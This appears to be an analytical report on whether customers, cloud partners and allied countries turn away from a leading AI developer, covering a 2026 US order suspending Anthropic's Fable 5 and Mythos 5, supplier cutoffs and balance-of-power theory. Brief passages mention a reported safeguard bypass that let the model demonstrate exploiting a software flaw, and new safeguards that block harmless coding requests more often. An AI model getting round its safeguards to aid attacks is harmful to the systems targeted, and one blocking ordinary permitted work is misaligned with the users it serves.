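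Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It said new releases would essentially stop if the government held every developer to this standard. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often ask it about security risks and that it does not share the details.

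Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic that the finding was not very serious. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the information was still far from dangerous, according to GeekWire. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model able to write secure code. These experts may not have known everything the government knew, though. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

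The government began relaxing the order on 26 June, when it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Anthropic had improved its safeguards to block the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for testing them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

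### Why did the order cover only Anthropic?

An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

Taken at face value, this meets the definition of a provoked withdrawal, because the government would not have restricted Anthropic's models if they had been weaker. No other restriction from 2019 to 2026 was so clearly attributed to a developer's capability.

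But the official described a fixed level of capability, not a lead over other developers. Suppose the government restricts any model that scores above 100 on a test of hacking ability. If Anthropic's model scores 105 and OpenAI's scores 95, the government restricts only Anthropic. If OpenAI then reaches 105, the government restricts both, even though Anthropic no longer leads. The leading developer reaches any such level first, so a rule meant for everyone looks at first like it targets the leader.

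OpenAI's experience supports the idea of a fixed level. By the end of June it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". So the government restrained a second developer within weeks, though with a request rather than the kind of order it gave Anthropic.

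That difference may come from how the two companies responded. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* appeared alongside a report in which an official said the order was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. This is compatible with the other official's statement, since the government may have wanted to restrain the model because of its capability, then turned a request into an order because Anthropic refused to withdraw it.

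Anthropic's later tests complicate the official's explanation. Amazon had reported that Fable 5 showed how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, what Amazon found was not unique to Fable 5, and the order makes sense only as a precaution against what a more serious bypass might unlock.

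The timing is ambiguous too. The order came three days after Anthropic released its strongest public model, as one would expect if the government was reacting to the model's capability. But the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the release, for a different reason. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

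The government's resistance also eased even though Anthropic's lead had not shrunk. The model that returned on 1 July was as capable as the one that became unavailable on 12 June, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to consult the government about future releases.

The other simple explanation is bad relations between Anthropic and the government. An official complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic handled the release. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* pointed out that Anthropic had also gone ahead before the government had set up the security reviews promised in a June executive order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. That dispute probably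 influenced how quickly officials lost patience, but nobody has shown that it caused the order against Anthropic.

On balance, the June order was partly a response to what Anthropic's model could do. The order is much weaker evidence that the government objected to one company being ahead of the others.

### Was Amazon turning on the leader?

Amazon had a possible motive to seek restrictions on Anthropic, since it develops its own models and also invests in OpenAI. It could get a competitor restrained by going to the government, without breaking a contract or refusing a sale. The analyst Dion Hinchcliffe told Roytburg that Amazon was losing the race to build the best models, so it would not suffer much if the leader had a setback.

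But Amazon stood to lose money from the order. Its stake in Anthropic would lose about $1.9 billion on paper for every 1% the order took off Anthropic's value. Anthropic had also accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Roytburg. The shutdown removed Fable 5 from Amazon's cloud too, so Amazon lost the fees from reselling it. Amazon could have recovered some of those fees if customers switched to OpenAI's models on the same cloud, but that would hardly have made up for the loss on its Anthropic shares.

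It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the finding on a call with White House officials that had been arranged earlier to discuss something else. The officials then encouraged him to tell Bessent. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have asked for feedback before the call.

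Other details suggest that Amazon's warning was honest. Amazon told Anthropic about the problem before Jassy spoke to the White House. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models were a concern, which would be odd if he wanted to single out Anthropic. At least five other companies called, so Amazon's own interests can't explain every complaint, although some of those callers may have been competitors too. Much of this comes from people close to Amazon, who would naturally describe its conduct favourably.

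It is also unclear whether Jassy wanted a shutdown. Nobody had used export controls like this before, so the result would have been hard to predict. But Jassy must have known how badly the administration and Anthropic were getting along, and that a warning might therefore have serious consequences.

Amazon probably wasn't trying to bring down the leading AI developer. The best evidence would be how it treats other developers. If its researchers test OpenAI's new models as thoroughly, and its executives take comparable findings to the Treasury, the warning about Fable 5 was routine. Amazon has not said whether they do.

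### How the other partners responded

The cloud providers did not drop Anthropic over either episode. In March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. Sales through them still made up about half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, a period that includes nearly four months after the designations. When the June order ended, Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on all three providers' platforms.

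The industry supported Anthropic in court. Microsoft filed a brief in the California case asking the court to temporarily halt the designation. In the D.C. Circuit, technology trade associations backed Anthropic (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), as did a group of OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity.

These partners had their own reasons for siding with Anthropic. Many technology companies sell to the government, and some had built Claude into products that the Pentagon buys. The associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and might have to redesign their products. They also feared that the government could treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without warning. A company can therefore defend a dominant supplier in court while preparing to depend on it less.

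The partners were more cautious in June. After raising the alarm, Amazon stepped back from the talks between Anthropic and the government. It then joined Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, so that developers and officials could use the same basis for deciding when to act. This gives Anthropic's competitors some influence over the standard that will apply to its models, though the same standard is supposed to apply to theirs.

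Anthropic's suppliers also kept signing contracts with it and buying its shares, even after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. There is no public record of any partner using the disputes to bargain for a better price.

### What the restrictions cost Anthropic

By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, by its own count, and it planned to use several suppliers from then on. It announced this during the June dispute, when it had good reason to make the change sound easy. Civilian agencies also dropped Claude within days of Trump's announcement, but the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing restored it on 3 April, after the California court intervened.

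The direct loss was small. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $50 million per half-year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. So the agreement could have provided no more than about

$50 million ÷ $16.3 billion ≈ 0.3%

of the total.

Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if the restrictions took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue.

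That was a forecast made in a lawsuit, and the California court suspended the broadest measures within a month. Nothing on that scale showed up in Anthropic's results. Its revenue kept growing rapidly, and in May investors valued it at $965 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but it was short of compute for much of that time, so it could probably have sold other customers the capacity that nervous ones gave up.

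The effect of the June order is harder to measure because Anthropic has not published weekly sales. The company lost its two best models for 18 days but could still sell the rest. It struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, but Fable 5 was back on the first day of that quarter, so the shutdown can't have directly reduced those sales. The new safeguards may have reduced them slightly, since they block harmless coding requests more often than before.

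The order may weaken customers' trust over time. It showed that a decision in Washington could cut off a customer anywhere from Anthropic's best model overnight, and some European politicians responded by calling for less dependence on American AI. The analyst David Linthicum expected foreign customers to move gradually to domestic suppliers, though no European supplier offers an equivalent. These customers would be reacting to the US government's power over American companies, so they would have much the same worry about a model from OpenAI or Google.

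## Do business customers move away from the strongest developer?

Business customers have moved a lot of work away from the strongest developers, mostly to save money, and there is little sign that they do so because a developer is dominant. A company would be turning against the leader if it dropped Claude because Anthropic had pulled ahead. Many companies buy from several developers, but those that do so in case one raises its prices would do the same whoever led. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly despite this.

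### How companies divide their work

Many companies now choose a different model for each kind of task. The food delivery company DoorDash sends "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, and keeps Anthropic's Fable for "the hardest work", according to Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms* (2026). DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said this combination cost less than using Anthropic's models alone and worked much better. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* reports that Airbnb uses 13 AI models, including Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. The German manufacturer Siemens combines Chinese, American and French models and says it wants "flexibility", according to 최's *美·유럽 기업들, 비용 절감 위해 中 AI모델로 이동 가속*.

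The price differences are very large. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, compared with $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose a company needs 100 million tokens of output. Fable alone would cost $5,000. If GLM-5.2 can handle 80% of the work, the bill falls to

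20 × $50 + 80 × $4.40 = $1,352

and the company saves 73%. Anthropic now gets only a fifth of the company's tokens, but it still gets $1,000 of the $1,352, or about 74% of the money. Figures that count tokens can therefore make a leading developer's position look much weaker than it is.

The best public data on switching come from OpenRouter and count tokens. Chinese models' share of the tokens that US companies used there averaged 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures in Global Times. It was above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026 until at least early July, and peaked at 46%. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

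OpenRouter's data leave out a lot of the use of both Chinese and American models, so they could understate or overstate the Chinese share. They don't include a company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, or a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud. The increase since 2025 is too large to dismiss, but the level on OpenRouter is weak evidence of how much American businesses as a whole use Chinese models.

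Data on how many companies use more than one developer are worse. The number of Microsoft customers building with several models grew fivefold, but there is no published starting number from which to calculate a share of companies.

### Why companies switch, and how quickly

Price is the reason companies most often give for switching. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants for email and calendars, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll of over two dozen people. In June 2026 it moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4. Its founder, Flo Crivello, called the model "just 10x cheaper" in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also replaced flat fees with per-token charges for some business customers, which made their bills much larger, according to 최.

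Reliability matters too. The Decoder reported that David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but switched to OpenAI in spring 2026 because Claude kept going down. Claude would probably have been more reliable if it had been less popular, and Retool might well have stayed, so this departure could count as provoked in the same literal sense as some of Microsoft's refusals to build for OpenAI. But Retool left because it wanted a service that worked, and it moved to another of the strongest developers.

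How quickly a company can switch depends on how it uses the model. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An American model embedded in the same way would presumably be just as slow to replace. Once engineers have tuned a large system to one model's behavior, they have to test everything again with the next one.

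### Claude Code and the tools that run on Claude

Business customers' best reason to fear a powerful supplier is that it can compete with them or cut them off. Makers of coding tools face both dangers. Cursor and Windsurf became popular partly by giving programmers access to Claude, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* presents a model of foreclosure in which a developer in this position has some incentive to serve its own tool better than competing ones.

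Despite competition from Claude Code, Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in the year before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Anthropic also kept supplying it. When OpenAI announced that month that it would stop selling to Cursor, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised to "continue to increase compute" for Claude in Cursor, according to Digital Trends' *Stung by OpenAI pulling GPT models from Cursor* (2026). Anthropic earns money whenever a Cursor user chooses Claude, so it would gain from driving Cursor away only if many of those users switched to Claude Code.

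Cursor still reduced its dependence on outside developers. It built Composer 2, its main own-brand model, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and offered it at a fraction of competitors' prices, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Low cost alone is enough to explain this choice, but a company whose main supplier sells a competing product also has reason to want a model that nobody can take back.

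### Windsurf loses Claude

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice, which would be too little time for a company that needs six months to replace a model.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed on stage on 5 June that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf for $3 billion. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (Zeff, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of compute (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025).

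The treatment of other coding tools supports Kaplan's main explanation. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot seem to have had direct access from the first day while Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar (2025). All of them competed with Claude Code, so a wish to protect Claude Code can't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. A shortage might explain why some company had to go without direct access, but not why it was Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Google hired Windsurf's leaders and licensed its technology, and that Cognition, the start-up that makes Devin, took over the rest. Cognition soon announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

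So Windsurf lost its supply of Claude because of who might acquire the company, and could have done little to prevent this except rely less on Claude. Anthropic was also the smaller company at the time, and was withholding its model from a stronger competitor.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI took a similar step against Cursor a year later, but gave more notice. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's contract on 12 November and supply no new models before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX.

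OpenAI may have had other motives. SpaceX develops the competing Grok models, and Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI. None of these motives has much to do with Cursor's conduct. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

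Cursor was in a much better position than Windsurf had been, because OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. OpenAI let the November deadline pass, and on 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The new contract has stronger protections against misuse, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI.

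These cases give business customers good reason to keep a second supplier, but not much reason to avoid the strongest developer in particular. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, and OpenAI threatened Cursor after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business revenue. A customer that moved to a weaker developer would face the same risk if one of that developer's competitors bought the customer.

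### Google limits Meta's use of Gemini

Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not provide as much capacity as Meta wanted, the Financial Times reported on 28 June 2026. Meta had been using Gemini to find scams and harmful posts because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models, according to Quartz (2026). Google had told Meta about the limit around March, and the limit delayed some of Meta's internal projects, according to Digital Pakistan.

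The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. Reuters wrote in *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. Google had a possible reason to hold Meta back, since Meta develops competing models, but the evidence for a real shortage is strong. Several other customers also got less than they wanted. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) described Google's own scientists waiting in line for chips that May. According to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026), Google had even agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia chips. Google would have had little reason to pay that much if it had enough chips of its own.

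Google's capacity limit affected Meta more than the other customers, apparently because Meta had asked for much more. Nobody has published what fraction of each customer's request Google met, so a bias against Meta remains possible. Meta responded by telling staff to use fewer tokens and by moving more work to Muse Spark, its newer in-house model. It had already begun that move, so the limit probably only sped it up. A large customer has much the same reason to leave a supplier that runs out of capacity as one that turns hostile.

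### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor told Congress

Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, produced the most detailed account of why American companies choose Chinese models. During a seven-month investigation, they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their report on 20 November.

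Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. Both companies said they had never paid a Chinese developer, since anyone can download the models for free.

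According to Uren, all three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. None of them listed distrust of the leading American developers. The reason closest to distrust is flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones, but a company can adjust an open-weight model to its own data, which is useful even if it trusts every supplier.

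The chairs had suggested a motive closer to distrust. They wrote to DoorDash that July that companies might want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The chairs want the United States to develop its own open-weight models, and complaints about Anthropic or OpenAI would have helped their case, so they had little reason to play such complaints down. The companies may have been more guarded, because they were explaining a politically awkward choice to Congress, and a customer that still buys from Anthropic has little to gain by criticising it in public. Three companies are also a very small sample.

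Price also seems to have influenced Airbnb's choice of models before the investigation. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen and didn't use OpenAI's latest models much in its products "because there are faster and cheaper models", as quoted in SlashGear's *China's Open-Source AI Models Might Be Outpacing American Companies In Cost* (2026). Lindy gave almost the same reason for leaving Anthropic in 2026. Customers moved from whichever expensive model they had been using, as we would expect if they were reacting to price.

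Airbnb also still uses American developers' models. It said in November 2026 that the vast majority of its AI use involved them, according to etnet's *華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況* (2026). Airbnb had an incentive to say so, because the US government was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI.

Political worries are now pushing some customers away from Chinese models. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Chinese models may also become less freely available. The chairs wrote that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. But a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, whereas Anthropic's customers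 lost access to Fable 5 within hours in June. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that shutdown had exposed the danger of depending on a single company, as 최 reported. However, Gomez sells a competing product, and an order by the US government caused the shutdown.

### The leader kept growing

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April, The Decoder reported. Customers were supposedly leaving during these months, when Chinese models' share on OpenRouter settled above 30%.

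Both could happen because companies were using far more AI. Suppose a customer triples its spending on AI and cuts the leading developer's share of it from 90% to 60%. The developer's revenue from that customer still doubles:

3 × 60% ÷ 90% = 2

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in about four months, just as it was overtaking OpenAI among businesses. That would have been very unlikely if fear of its dominance had been driving many customers away, though the company might have grown even faster if nobody had switched. Its harder third quarter doesn't suggest such a fear either, because its trouble came from OpenAI, a competitor at least as powerful.

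During the compute shortage, a departure like Retool's cost Anthropic little, because other customers wanted the capacity. But if compute became plentiful and many customers moved their routine work to cheaper models, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips nobody needed under its take-or-pay contracts.

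## Do allied countries turn away from the leading country's AI?

Allied countries often talk about depending less on American AI, and several are paying for their own computing capacity. But most still rely on American models and chips, and they made most of their plans to become less dependent before the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's best models. Political scientists have argued for decades about when weaker states resist a much stronger one, and their work helps explain why the response has been mild.

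### Why weaker states resist the strongest, or join it

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known account of why states resist a dominant power. Waltz argued that because no world government protects states from each other, a very powerful state worries the rest whatever it intends. They respond by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or combining against the strongest state (external balancing). He thought this made lasting domination by one state nearly impossible.

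Waltz didn't claim to know how long balancing would take. Years after the Soviet Union collapsed, no coalition had formed against the United States, and Waltz wrote that "balances disturbed will one day be restored", as Ikenberry noted in *America Unrivaled* (2002). Without a time limit, the theory is hard to refute, since a coalition could always form later.

Stephen Walt argued in the 1980s that states balance against threats rather than power. How threatening a state seems depends on its power, its distance, its ability to attack, and what others think it intends. A strong state that is distant and friendly may therefore have many allies, while a weaker neighbour with a large army and hostile aims may lead other states to ally against it.

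Weaker states can also bandwagon, which means siding with the strongest state. They may do so out of fear, but Randall Schweller emphasised that states often pick the side that offers them the most.

*The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) combines these ideas into a curve. As a state grows stronger, it at first attracts allies and deters enemies. Beyond some point, its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it keeps growing, it eventually becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, so the others have to side with it. On this account, a leader is in most danger when it is strong enough to frighten others but still weak enough for them to stop.

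### Why a very large lead may deter resistance

Many scholars in the 1990s expected American dominance to be brief. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for that, as *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts. Brooks and Wohlforth developed the argument in *World Out of Balance* (2008). They say balance-of-power theory explains how states stop a country from becoming dominant, but not how they respond once it is dominant. They argue that past a certain threshold, a larger lead makes resistance less likely.

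Their figures for 2006 show why. The United States spent $528.6 billion on defence, while China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain together spent $277.2 billion, about half as much. The six had larger economies in total, at $15,479 billion to America's $13,245 billion. But if only Britain had stayed out of a coalition, the other five would have had

$15,479 billion − $2,374 billion = $13,105 billion

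which is slightly less than the United States alone. The same is true of Japan, Germany and China. The United States could therefore have kept the coalition smaller than itself by winning over any one of those four.

Each potential member also has an incentive to let the others bear the burden, just as each supplier would rather another supplier acted. A country that arms itself against a distant leader may alarm its own neighbours, who may then move closer to the leader. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that all the other major powers are in or near Eurasia, while the United States is an ocean away. For most of them, local rivals are the more urgent problem.

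The evidence at the time supported this view. The American share of the major powers' military spending rose from 47% in 1991 to 66% in 2006, and no opposing alliance formed. Since 2006, however, China has built up its armed forces, and its economy has grown from a fifth of the size of America's to nearly two thirds at market exchange rates. So even a huge lead can shrink within two decades if the challenger is large enough and isn't one of the leader's allies.

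Christopher Layne argued in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that the absence of a new balance of power doesn't prove that nobody is trying to create one. He thought second-tier states were "leash-slipping", building enough strength to act without the leader's permission while avoiding a confrontation with it. Leash-slipping is a better description than balancing for most of the AI projects that allied governments have proposed.

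### What happened in earlier state systems

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) tested the theory that great powers ally against the strongest among them, using five centuries of alliances beginning in 1495. Great powers often combined against the state with the strongest army in Europe, but much less often against the state with the strongest navy in the world. The more the leading sea power dominated, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and great powers were more likely to ally with it than against it.

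The explanation is that armies can cross a border, seize territory and overthrow a government, whereas sea powers mostly want access to markets. The leading sea power has usually been the leading trading economy too, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth. Levy and Thompson accept that other countries may resent poor terms of trade, but say they fear invasion far more. The finding covers a long period but rests on only the handful of states that have ever led at sea.

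Waltz claimed that balancing occurs in every era, but the theory came mostly from European history. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore uses eight case studies from outside Europe or from earlier times, including ancient Assyria, India and China, to examine whether states usually resisted a rising power and whether they succeeded. The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019).

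Resistance often failed because the threatened states couldn't act together. In ancient China, the rivals of the state of Qin repeatedly formed alliances against it. Qin broke up these alliances by making separate offers to their members, and by 221 BC it had conquered all its rivals. In a related article cited by Brooks and Wohlforth, Wohlforth and several co-authors found that the temptation to leave balancing to others undermined it throughout eight international systems.

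This evidence counts against the strong version of the theory, in which domination always provokes an effective response. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books, reaches the same conclusion but allows that a weaker version may hold. According to Oxford University Press, a dominant state needs some legitimacy as well as power to stay dominant, and has to know where to stop. Imperial China, for example, mostly left Korea, Japan and Vietnam unconquered, and managed relations with them through ceremonies and exchanges of gifts.

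### What carries over to AI

American dominance in AI is more like sea power than like a large army next door. The United States sells access to its models and doesn't take territory, so Levy and Thompson's evidence suggests that its allies should mostly stay on its side. The large-lead argument supports the same conclusion, because catching up is very expensive.

Walt's theory is less reassuring, because American companies are far ahead of those in allied countries, and distance offers no protection when a supplier can withdraw an online service within hours. The strongest models can also help attack other countries' computer systems. Intentions may matter most. Allies have little reason to balance against the United States if they trust its government, but each arbitrary decision it makes gives them slightly more reason to do so.

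Some of the theory about military alliances doesn't apply to AI, because allies can't combine two second-rate models into a first-rate one the way they can combine two armies into a stronger force. To match the leader, they would have to put their chips and researchers into a single project, which means giving up more control than most military alliances require.

Losing access to the best AI model is also less dangerous than losing a war, which can end a country's independence. A country that is cut off can usually buy the second-best model, and so far that has made dependence on the leading country's AI much easier to tolerate.

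### "Unplugged overnight"

Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a June order about cybersecurity, and the US government seems to have given little thought to its allies. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called the rest of the world "mere collateral damage" of American domestic policy (Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*).

Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe reacted by comparing AI to electricity and saying that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, Nolan reported. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister who is running for president in 2027, said a country that depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

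Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that "a foreign government" had switched off a model that British hospitals, companies and researchers were using. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, also blamed Britain for putting regulating AI ahead of building its own models.

None of the four was a minister at the time, so none had to find money for an alternative. Their remarks are good evidence of how the shutdown looked from abroad but weak evidence of what governments would do about it.

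In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (2026), Bracy reports more modest advice for businesses. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, suggested that they plan for AI models becoming unavailable. They can do that by keeping a second supplier, which may also be American.

### Money, procurement and computing projects

It's tempting to treat everything Europe has done about AI independence since June as a response to the shutdown. The dates don't support this.

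| Step | Date | Before or after the shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| EU announces €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" | February 2025 | Before |
| France tells ministries to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027 | January 2026 | Before |
| European Commission proposes its Technological Sovereignty Package | Early June 2026 | Before |
| Canada publishes a national AI strategy that promises more sovereignty | The week of the shutdown | Too early to be a response |
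| French developer Mistral raises €3 billion | September 2026 | After |
| EU plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion | November 2026 | After, but enlarges an older plan |

The gigafactories, large computing centres for training AI models, are the EU's biggest AI project. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave the €30 billion figure at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She also said Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole.

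The shutdown may have helped the budget grow from €20 billion to €30 billion, but strong demand for gigafactory sites could explain the increase on its own. By June 2025, the Commission had already received 76 expressions of interest in hosting or building gigafactories, many more than it had planned for.

The €30 billion budget for seven gigafactories comes to about €4.3 billion each, which is large for a public research project but small by the leading developers' standards. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google alone is more than three times the budget for all seven. The gigafactories will also serve many companies and researchers, so no single European developer will get all their capacity.

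They will probably also run mainly on American chips, but they will still make Europe safer in one respect. The US government can block future shipments of chips, but it can't easily switch off chips already installed in Europe. Access to a model hosted in the United States can end the same evening, as it did in June.

Buyers have changed suppliers mainly for ordinary software. Bracy cites a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that are leaving American technology companies, or plan to, because they fear a "kill switch". In 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software after the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor. Office software has nothing to do with who leads in AI, so these buyers were reacting to American political power.

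The Commission's sovereignty package covers semiconductors, AI, cloud services and open-source software. It was only a proposal in June, and such measures need the agreement of member states and the European Parliament to become law. The French armed forces had signed a framework agreement with Mistral by January 2026, but a military would often prefer a domestic supplier for secret work even if it trusted Washington.

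### A joint developer for $500 billion

In an essay, Leicht calls most current talk of AI independence "sovereignty theatre" and proposes that allied governments achieve real independence by jointly creating a single developer able to match the best American ones. It would work like a private company, but governments would pay most of the early cost and own much of the company, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus.

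Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, and warns that the individual figures are guesses.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win and keep public support, such as energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | $65 billion |
| Buying the best parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
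| Renting computing power until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to competitors' AI coding agents | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, so the total is consistent with its parts. More than half goes on computing. If each of the seven EU gigafactories had 100,000 chips, roughly the scale the Commission first had in mind, they would have

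700,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 23%

of the chips that Leicht thinks the project needs.

The likely core members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Japan, South Korea and Britain would contribute a great deal, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. As Brooks and Wohlforth argue, local dangers make it harder to resist a distant leader. Washington could also offer one member data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for leaving, much as Qin induced states to leave its rivals' alliances. Leicht proposes requiring members to commit most of their money and facilities in advance, so that a country that leaves can't take them back.

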